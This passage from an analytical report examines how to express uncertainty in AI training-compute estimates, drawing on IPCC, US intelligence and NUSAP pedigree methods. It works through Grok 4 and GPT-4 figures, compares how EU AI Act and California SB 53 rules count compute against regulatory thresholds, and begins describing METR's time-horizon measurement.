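| The probability of an event or range | That probability, if confidence is at least high | Meta used more than 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B |
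| A full probability distribution | Its percentiles, if confidence is at least high | Simulated cost of MiniMax's final training runs |

Forecasters can easily choose a row too far down this table, because a simulation always produces a full distribution, however poor its inputs. Denain and Wu's simulation gave percentiles for the cost of MiniMax's runs, but about 40% of the total came from one poorly documented video model. An IPCC author might not have been confident enough to publish those percentiles without a warning.

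An IPCC author who gives a probability without a level of confidence implies that confidence is high or very high. Readers of compute databases can't assume this, because Epoch AI's bands are all 90% intervals, including those around figures graded Speculative.

### Confidence and likelihood in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies follow a similar standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the analyst's basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. The standard has seven likelihood terms, most of which resemble the IPCC's but stand for different probabilities:

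| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

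An event with a probability of 85% is "very likely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author. At 40% it is "unlikely" to the analyst and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC author. Epoch AI's database uses "Likely" as a label for estimates with a 90% interval of a factor of 10, not as a probability.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Researchers at National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, traced the rule to senior officials who had complained that such sentences confused them. Even with the rule, agencies still disagreed about what confidence meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The researchers called the two judgements "separate but not separable", because the quality of the sources affects both. They thought it plausible to write that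 one country will probably invade another and that confidence is moderate, but nonsensical to write that it will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low.

A precise compute estimate can reasonably have low confidence if it depends on an uncertain condition. The leaked details of GPT-4's training imply that it took 1.9×10^25 to 2.4×10^25 FLOP, but only if the leak is genuine. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging a condition and what follows from it separately. An analyst could write: "The leak is probably genuine, though the evidence for this is limited. If it is genuine, OpenAI used 1.9×10^25 to 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4."

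An unconditional range has to be wider because it allows for the possibility that somebody invented the leak. If an analyst widens the range for that reason and also gives the figure a poor grade, readers need to know that the range already includes the doubt about the source, or cautious readers will count that doubt twice.

In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a two-part statement that gave a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that the agency's director, Samuel Wilson, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency dropped the trial, but some of its later reports still gave percentages or chances out of ten.

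### How people read the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers know them. Psychologists have found that people attach different numbers to the same phrase, and that even one person's idea of "likely" covers a broad range. People can also interpret a phrase differently depending on whether it describes the success or failure of a military operation, or on what they already think about a subject such as climate change. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Using numbers doesn't remove every such effect, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

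The IPCC's own reports have had these problems. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises a summary for policymakers that used the terms without printing numbers beside them. It also complains that "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement adds little more than "in our judgement". *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes that critics found the scales unclear and their use inconsistent, and that the framework had not changed since 2010. IPCC authors had also increasingly used confidence terms, which have no numbers attached.

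None of this research was about AI compute, but there is little reason to expect people to read "Speculative" or "High-precision" more consistently. The easiest remedy is to print the range beside the label every time, because few people will look up a definition in the documentation.

### NUSAP

Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed NUSAP in 1990 for scientific figures that inform policy. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the error range, the assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says these three cover inexactness, unreliability and ignorance, respectively.

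Unlike the letters of the Admiralty code, the pedigree has several scores, each for a different weakness. Users choose criteria to suit the problem. According to Ciroth (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, three published applications used 4, 7 and 39 criteria. *Towards a Synthesis* applied NUSAP in three case studies of increasing complexity, because statistical methods alone had captured only part of the uncertainty.

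In NUSAP, the pedigree appears next to the spread and doesn't change it. A figure can therefore have a narrow spread and a poor pedigree, which might mean someone calculated it precisely from doubtful inputs.

### From scores to a spread

Weidema and Wesnæs adapted the pedigree matrix for life-cycle assessment in 1996, with five criteria and scores from 1 (best) to 5. The database ecoinvent, which supplies emissions data for such assessments, then took the extra step of converting the scores into a spread. GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a guide for companies that count their greenhouse gas emissions, has a simplified version with four grades. Each grade has an uncertainty factor for each criterion:

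| Grade | Precision | Completeness | Match in time | Match in place | Match in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Fair | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Poor | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

There is also a basic factor for the kind of quantity, because even perfect data vary. It is 1.05 for electricity and 3.00 for infrastructure, for example. If U₁ to U₅ are the five factors from the table and U_b is the basic factor, the combined factor is:

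95% factor = exp(√[(ln U₁)² + (ln U₂)² + (ln U₃)² + (ln U₄)² + (ln U₅)² + (ln U_b)²])

This is the usual rule for combining independent errors on a logarithmic scale. The result is a log-normal distribution, which suits emissions and compute because neither can be negative. ecoinvent's *Uncertainties* describes the same calculation in terms of variances. The user adds the variances for the five scores to the basic variance, then takes the square root of the total to get the spread.

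The formula is simple, but GHG Protocol appears to get the range wrong in its own example, a toner cartridge with emissions of 155 kg of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 15 kg. The individual contributions in the example add up to 0.14, which is the squared logarithm of the geometric standard deviation. The geometric standard deviation is therefore e^√0.14, or about 1.45. Squaring it gives a 95% factor of about 2.1, so the range should be roughly 73 to 328 kg. According to the guide, ignoring correlations between inputs makes the range too wide, but for compute, ignoring the correlations created by shared assumptions more often makes it too narrow.

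When users lack the information to score a figure, the GHG Protocol tells them to enter "poor", so that missing information widens the range. This is a better default than Epoch AI's practice of ignoring empty fields when it assigns a confidence label.

### Grok 4 as a worked example

xAI's Grok 4 is a good test because Epoch AI's figure of about 5×10^26 FLOP makes it the largest known training run, and forecasts depend on it. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the training of Grok-3, the previous model, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. Epoch AI relied largely on public statements by xAI, which it called "often vague", and warned that both the chip-hours and the FLOP figure are quite uncertain.

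The chip-hours provide a check on the FLOP figure. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million chip-hours could do at most 8.8×10^26 FLOP, so 5×10^26 implies a utilisation of 57%, about equal to the highest figure Epoch AI has collected for a large run. At the 8-bit peak, the utilisation would be 29%, which is ordinary. At the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, the same chip-hours give 2.6×10^26 to 4.4×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit and 5.3×10^26 to 8.8×10^26 in 8-bit. So even if 246 million is exactly right, the compute could plausibly be from 2.6×10^26 to 8.8×10^26 FLOP.

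The size of the scale-up is also uncertain. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it spent 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok-3. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and its figure for Grok 4 is only about 9% higher. If the rest of the training took the same compute for both models, these figures imply that reinforcement learning was only about 1% of Grok-3's total. Under the same assumption, Grok 4 took 6.7×10^26 FLOP if the share was 5%, and 8.7×10^26 if it was 10%. It is also unclear whether xAI's "10 times" refers to operations or chip-time, which could differ a lot because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

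In NUSAP form, the estimate could look like this. The last three entries are illustrative judgements, which neither Epoch AI nor anyone at xAI has endorsed.

| Element | Entry for Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 5 |
| Unit | 10^26 FLOP of training compute |
| Spread | 90% interval of a factor of 3, borrowed from Epoch AI's label for Grok-3 |
| Assessment | Good enough for the order of magnitude, but not for ranking Grok 4 against a close rival |
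| Pedigree | Precision poor, completeness fair, time very good, place very good, technology fair |

The assessment and pedigree would also be useful for figures that depend on this one. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, using a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and treating the number of hours as known. A reader who saw only the price range might think the cost was accurate to within 10%. Epoch AI also got $490 million from the cost of buying and powering the hardware, but that calculation depends on the size and length of the same run. Anyone who copied the cost into another table would need to include the warning about the chip-hours.

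GHG Protocol's factors turn the pedigree into a spread as follows. The scores are again illustrative.

| Criterion | Score | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Poor | xAI's statements were vague | 1.50 |
| Completeness | Fair | xAI described only part of the training | 1.10 |
| Match in time | Very good | Grok-3 came out only five months earlier | 1.00 |
| Match in place | Very good | Same company and site | 1.00 |
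| Match in technology | Fair | Grok 4 had much more reinforcement learning | 1.50 |
| Basic factor | None for computing | Value for electricity | 1.05 |

exp(√[0.164 + 0.009 + 0 + 0 + 0.164 + 0.002]) = 1.79

This is a 95% interval. The equivalent 90% interval, the level Epoch AI uses, is 3.1×10^26 to 8.1×10^26 FLOP, a factor of 1.6 either way. That is almost certainly too narrow, because number format and utilisation alone give a wider range, even without any error in the chip-hours.

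Even if every criterion were scored "poor", the 90% interval would be only a factor of 2.1, so an estimate with the worst possible pedigree would look more certain than Epoch AI's Confident band. The matrix's uncertainty factors come from a field where bad data might be off by tens of percent. The criteria also suit AI compute poorly. A common version of the matrix gives data less than three years old the best score for age, but frontier compute grows about 125-fold in three years. Location is also a criterion, but a data centre's location doesn't affect the number of operations.

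Ciroth later derived new factors from data on vehicles and industrial plants. The new factors are geometric standard deviations, while the GHG Protocol's are squared geometric standard deviations. Ciroth judged most of the new factors similar to the old ones, but seems to have compared them without squaring the new ones. For a middling match in technology, the new factor is 1.65, or 2.7 when squared, compared with 1.20 for the old factor.

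The GHG Protocol's "fair" is roughly a 4 on ecoinvent's five-point scale and its "poor" roughly a 5, but Ciroth had no factor for a reliability score of 5. If reliability, completeness and technology each score 4 and the rest score 1, the 90% interval for Grok 4 becomes a factor of 4.4. If technology scores 3 instead, the factor is 3.3. Ciroth admitted that technology scores were hard to assign, because the definitions don't make clear when one technology is different from another.

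The choice matters because it changes the estimated chance that xAI used more than 10^27 FLOP. The last column below gives that chance, assuming a log-normal distribution centred on 5×10^26.

| Source of the spread | 90% factor | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of more than 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree with GHG Protocol's factors | 1.6 | 3.1×10^26 to 8.1×10^26 | 1% |
| Epoch AI's Confident band | 3 | 1.7×10^26 to 1.5×10^27 | 15% |
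| Pedigree with Ciroth's factors | 4.4 | 1.1×10^26 to 2.2×10^27 | 22% |
| Epoch AI's Likely band | 10 | 5×10^25 to 5×10^27 | 31% |

Epoch AI labels Grok-3 "High-precision", which probably corresponds to the Confident band, though Epoch's warning about Grok 4 could justify a wider band. Ciroth's factors give a width between the Confident and Likely bands. That width looks reasonable, but the factors were derived from data on things like cars and power stations, so there is no reason to expect them to be accurate for training runs.

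### Whether to turn grades into ranges

The argument for converting grades into ranges has three premises: users need numbers, the type of source predicts the size of the error, and analysts can calibrate the conversion against known cases.

Many users need numbers. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and cites Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 as background. A forecaster would want to know the chance that xAI had already trained such a model, which a grade of B3 can't provide.

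Analysts who have no compute estimate for a model often have to leave it out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses past releases with compute estimates to project the number of large models. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had an estimate. Including the rest would have raised the projected total for 2030 only from 140 to 155 models, so leaving them out made little difference. It would matter more in a study of the few largest models, where missing figures are common.

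The type of source only partly predicts the error. Calculations from published parameters and training data seem more accurate than estimates from test scores, which were off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch AI tested them. But OpenAI's published chip-time for ImageGPT left the compute uncertain by a factor of 13. For leaks, there is no set of cases with known answers to check against.

Life-cycle assessment has far more data, but its scores still don't predict errors very consistently. For a middling score on technology match, Ciroth found a factor of 1.65 in one vehicle database and 1.07 in another. For a middling score on location match, the factor was 1.48 in North American transport statistics and 1.08 in a European register with more than 100,000 records.

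Also, Ciroth's method measured the spread within a group, which is slightly different from error. For technology, he started with a narrow group, such as mid-sized diesel cars of one emission standard in city traffic, and the spread of emissions grew as he added other cars. This shows how far wrong an assessor could be after picking a car at random from the wider group, but a careful assessor would adjust for the known differences, as Epoch AI did when it adjusted Grok-3's figure to account for the extra training.

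Calibration is the weakest premise. Ecoinvent's earlier uncertainty factors came from expert judgement, with no documented evidence. *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent* (Ciroth, Muller and colleagues, 2013) presented the new factors as a first attempt that later data could change. The 2012 report had no value for the worst score on three of the five criteria, and it kept the old basic factors because suitable measurements hardly existed. These gaps remained even though companies and governments in the field routinely measure emissions.

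AI has far fewer cases. Suppose an analyst had seven independent estimates from one type of source, knew the true values, and found that a factor of 3 was the best fit for a 90% interval. The correct factor could still plausibly be anything from about 2 to 9. With 50 cases the range would narrow to about 2.5 to 3.9, but 50 cases for each of six types of evidence would mean 300 models. Models with published compute are also the wrong sample, since the conversion is meant for models whose developers don't publish it. A table that worked for pretraining in 2023 could also be out of date for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

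Supporters of conversion can reply that an expert's rough interval is better than no interval, and the 10^27 question supports them. Suppose the correct interval for Grok 4 is a factor of 10, which gives a 31% chance that xAI used more than 10^27 FLOP. A reader who takes 5×10^26 as exact would put the chance at zero. A reader with a factor-of-3 interval would put it at 15%, which is still too low but only about half as far off. Experts can probably also judge the width better than most readers, who may not know that the number format alone can change the answer by a factor of 2.

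The reply is a good argument against publishing a bare figure, but an analyst could also publish a grade with a short explanation and no range. That is better when the main doubt is whether a source is genuine and nobody has any basis for a probability. Omitting the range also avoids the risk that readers mistake a guess for a statistical result. The case for a range is stronger for Grok 4, because most of the doubt is about ordinary inputs such as utilisation, for which there is at least some evidence.

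A universal table of factors is therefore hard to justify for compute, but a range that an expert sets for one model is not. The expert should publish the reasons and any scores with the range, so that other people can redo the conversion if better evidence appears. If several experts contribute, each should write down a range before they discuss it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise, because groups tend to settle on a shared view and become too sure of it. Epoch AI similarly asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80% range for future investment in the largest training run, which it used in its projections. It may eventually be possible to check some of those forecasts against actual investment, which would show how well the staff judge their own uncertainty.

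## What counts as training compute, and how precise a threshold needs it to be

Two analysts could agree on every number in a developer's complete records and still report training compute figures that differ severalfold, because they disagree about which operations to count. An error range doesn't cover this disagreement, since it describes uncertainty about a single true value. The problem is most serious when a law applies only to models above a compute threshold.

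### Three definitions

Everyone counts pretraining as training compute. When EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The other parts have grown since then. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning. They also train models on synthetic data generated by other models, and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Many start from the weights of an existing model, and some abandon a run and try again.

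Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and for post-training, which is everything that adjusts the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That list doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

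The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total, and their definition is the broadest of the three. Developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

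| Compute used for | Epoch AI | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reused base model | Apparently yes | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs | No | No, unless the developer reuses the results | Not mentioned |

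Some of the European Commission's distinctions are hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 samples of text and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the experiment fails and the developer throws everything away, none of it counts. The compute for training a teacher model doesn't count either, but the compute the teacher uses to produce outputs probably does, under the general rule. The Commission also leaves out reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, although Epoch AI considers them an important source of capability.

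### One model with four totals

Suppose a developer takes a model with 50 billion active parameters, already pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, and continues pretraining it on another 5 trillion. A larger model with 200 billion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which the developer keeps 2 trillion. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on one.

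| Part of the work | Calculation | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the reused base model | 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion | 3.0 |
| Further pretraining | 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Assumed | 1.5 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 8.0 |
| Training the larger model | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 18.0 |
| Reward model | Assumed | 0.5 |
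| Abandoned run | Assumed | 1.5 |

The total depends on which rows one includes:

| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's new training | 3.0×10^24 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's definition, or SB 53 without synthetic data | 6.0×10^24 FLOP |
| The Commission's definition | 1.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Everything | 3.4×10^25 FLOP |

The largest total is 11 times the smallest, even though all the inputs are known. The model is above the EU threshold by the Commission's definition of training compute and below it by Epoch AI's. An analyst who looked up the model in Epoch AI's database would wrongly conclude that it wasn't subject to the EU's extra rules.

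If the developer published its synthetic text, the total under the European Commission's rules would fall from 1.4×10^25 to 6.0×10^24 FLOP, because the rules don't count compute used to generate synthetic data that is public. The Commission makes this exception because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for a developer who finds the text on the web, but the exception also lets the developer who generated the text get below the threshold without changing the model.

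The share of synthetic data in this example is deliberately high. For Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for relying on synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates that generating that data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. At that ratio, the Commission's total for the hypothetical model would be only 7.1×10^24 FLOP. The two definitions probably produce similar results for most models, but outsiders can't easily identify the exceptions because developers seldom disclose how much text they generated and discarded.

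### The precision the rules ask for

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 2×10^25 FLOP, the true value should be between 1.4×10^25 and 2.6×10^25. The Commission attaches no probability to this margin, so it is unclear how often an honest developer's estimate may fall outside it.

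The margin is much narrower than Epoch AI's Confident band, but developers have logs of their chips and running times. Even so, the Commission's own examples might not meet its standard. For one model, it multiplies 370,000 H100 chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives 6.5×10^23 FLOP. If utilisation was actually 30%, the correct figure is 40% lower.

Small differences in method can also use up most of the margin. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips perform about a third more operations. The Commission says developers need not count these repeated operations, but a developer working from hardware logs could easily include them.

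The Commission also allows the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for some "large" language models, but its test for "large" seems to contain a mistake. A model passes if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of a million tokens, one twelfth is only about 83,000, so practically every language model passes. The test should probably use the width of the model's layers instead of its parameter count, because the width determines how much the formula leaves out when a model trains on long texts.

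The Foundation Model Transparency Index requires less precision, only one significant figure. The range this leaves depends on the number reported. A report of 9×10^24 FLOP covers 8.5×10^24 to 9.5×10^24, while 1×10^25 covers 9.5×10^24 to 1.5×10^25. So a developer could satisfy the index by reporting 1×10^25 without revealing on which side of the EU threshold its model falls. Few developers report even this much, and some stop doing so. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, OLMo 2 met the requirement but OLMo 3 didn't.

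The two standards also measure different things. The index's rule covers how many digits a developer reports, and a developer could report a figure to one digit even if it is wrong by a factor of 5.

### The rules in December 2026

Both laws now apply. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, didn't suspend or defer these obligations. The 30% margin has less legal force than the threshold because it comes from the guidelines, which are not binding. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

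California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with SB 53.

The EU threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to an update.

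### The chance that a model is above the threshold

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which comes from leaked details of its training, is 2.1×10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the EU threshold, but whether it is safely above depends on the error range. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is short. Let E be the estimate, T the threshold and k the factor in the 90% band. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation is ln k ÷ 1.645, and:

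chance of exceeding T = Φ(ln(E/T) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. For GPT-4, E/T is 2.1, so ln(E/T) is 0.742.

| 90% band | Standard deviation | 0.742 ÷ standard deviation | Chance of more than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.668 | 1.11 | 87% |
| Factor of 10 | 1.400 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Factor of 31 | 2.088 | 0.36 | 64% |

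The last row uses the band implied by GPT-4's Speculative label. As the band gets wider, the chance moves towards 50% whatever the estimate is, so the 64% mainly reflects how wide GPT-4's band is.

An analyst who uses the evidence directly can do better. If the leak is genuine, GPT-4's compute was almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is genuine and that, if it isn't, the chance of being above the threshold is even:

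0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The leaked chip count and training time seem to describe one training run. The EU's definition also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. Including any that the figure omits can only increase the total, so under that definition the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is, if anything, higher.

The formula also gives the precision a threshold requires. If the 90% band is a factor of k either way, an estimate of k times the threshold means a 95% chance that the true compute is above it. To reach that 95% for the EU threshold, a Confident estimate has to be at least 3×10^25 FLOP, a Likely one 10^26 and a Speculative one 3.1×10^26. Precision therefore matters only for models near the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5×10^26 FLOP, would be high enough even if it were Speculative.

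Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove GPT-4 from the doubtful cases for most purposes, since its chance of exceeding the threshold would fall to 23% with the widest band. But Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5×10^26 and labels Speculative, would then have a 58% chance of exceeding it. With a higher threshold, the doubtful cases are newer models, whose developers have usually disclosed less.

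### What to do with a 64% chance

A 50% cutoff for the chance that a model exceeds the compute threshold makes sense if missing a dangerous model is as bad as wrongly regulating a harmless one. If the chance is 64%, treating the model as covered is the better choice as long as missing a dangerous model is at least 0.56 times as bad (0.36 ÷ 0.64). A regulator worried about severe accidents would use a much lower cutoff, and one worried about burdening small companies might want 90%.

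Regulators rarely have to make this choice, because they can ask the developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for incorrect answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first such requests on 29 August 2026. Those requests concerned safety, security and training data, but developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office that describes their computational resources.

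A 64% chance is a good reason to send such a request, but not to impose a fine. If the developer replied with 2.1×10^25 FLOP and a 30% margin, the whole range would be above the threshold, which would settle the question. With that margin, the question would stay open only if the reported figure were between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP. The question isn't urgent for GPT-4, since developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

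The AI Act also makes it less harmful to put a borderline model on the wrong side of the threshold at first, because mistakes in either direction can be corrected. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The developer can then argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

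A database keeper usually can't demand an answer, so the best course is to report the doubtful models separately. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose, and another 126 that were possibly above it. Two numbers are more useful than one total because a reader who thinks each doubtful model has an even chance of being above the threshold can add half of them and get an expected count of 264. Similarly, a model like GPT-4 with a 64% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP would add 0.64 to the expected count for that threshold.

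### Counting models above a threshold

The doubtful models can change a count considerably. In May 2025, Epoch AI wrote that at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP. That is close to 201 plus 126, so the total probably included the doubtful ones. Epoch considered only 156 of the 324 notable, and its forecasts cover only notable models. Using those forecasts to estimate a regulator's workload at a threshold far below the frontier would therefore give too low a number.

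Higher thresholds catch far fewer models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI projected how the second number would grow under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

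These counts also depend on which versions are treated as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted each released version separately would get a higher total from the same training runs.

One way to slow the growth of the count is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of 10 of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Such a rule requires two estimates, however, one for the model and one for the largest run. If each estimate has a 90% band of a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their ratio has a 90% band of a factor of 4.7.

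### Whether compute is still a good proxy

A precise compute figure is useful to a regulator only if compute helps predict what a model can do. Epoch AI argues that this link is getting weaker. It compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain came from the extra compute o1-high used while answering.

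DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because DeepSeek tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company that had turned another company's base model into R1-Zero would have stayed below that limit.

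Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, which predates today's chatbots, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Access to tools such as a web browser can also make a model more capable after training. Epoch AI doubts that adding more kinds of compute to the total would fix the problem, because researchers don't know how much each kind contributes or how they interact.

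The main reply, which Epoch AI also gives, is that compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can also audit the figure afterwards and compare it across companies. A threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

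Auditing may be harder than this suggests. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published, discusses how hard it is to verify the training runs that developers declare and to find undeclared ones. An audit can also confirm a compute total only after the developer and auditor have agreed on what to include.

The expectation about the most advanced models is also open to doubt. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If it counts compute the same way as California, most of them aren't frontier models under SB 53, although some are among the most capable in the world. The largest ones may still be above the threshold, which would be enough for the law to cover the company. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the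 duty to publish a safety framework falls on developers with revenues above $500 million that train models above 10^26, and the definitions are to be updated annually. California may therefore be able to respond if capable models keep needing less compute. But to choose a better threshold, it would need to measure capability, and those measurements also have errors.

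## Error ranges for time horizons

METR publishes a calculated error range with every time horizon. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for that figure as 5 to 66 hours. METR uses 95% intervals, and a rough conversion to 90% would make this one about as wide as Epoch AI's Confident band for compute. But the interval covers only some of the possible errors in the 12-hour estimate.

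### From task times to a horizon

METR tests models on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. When nobody tries a task or too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,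 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of the tasks.

Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The fit has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

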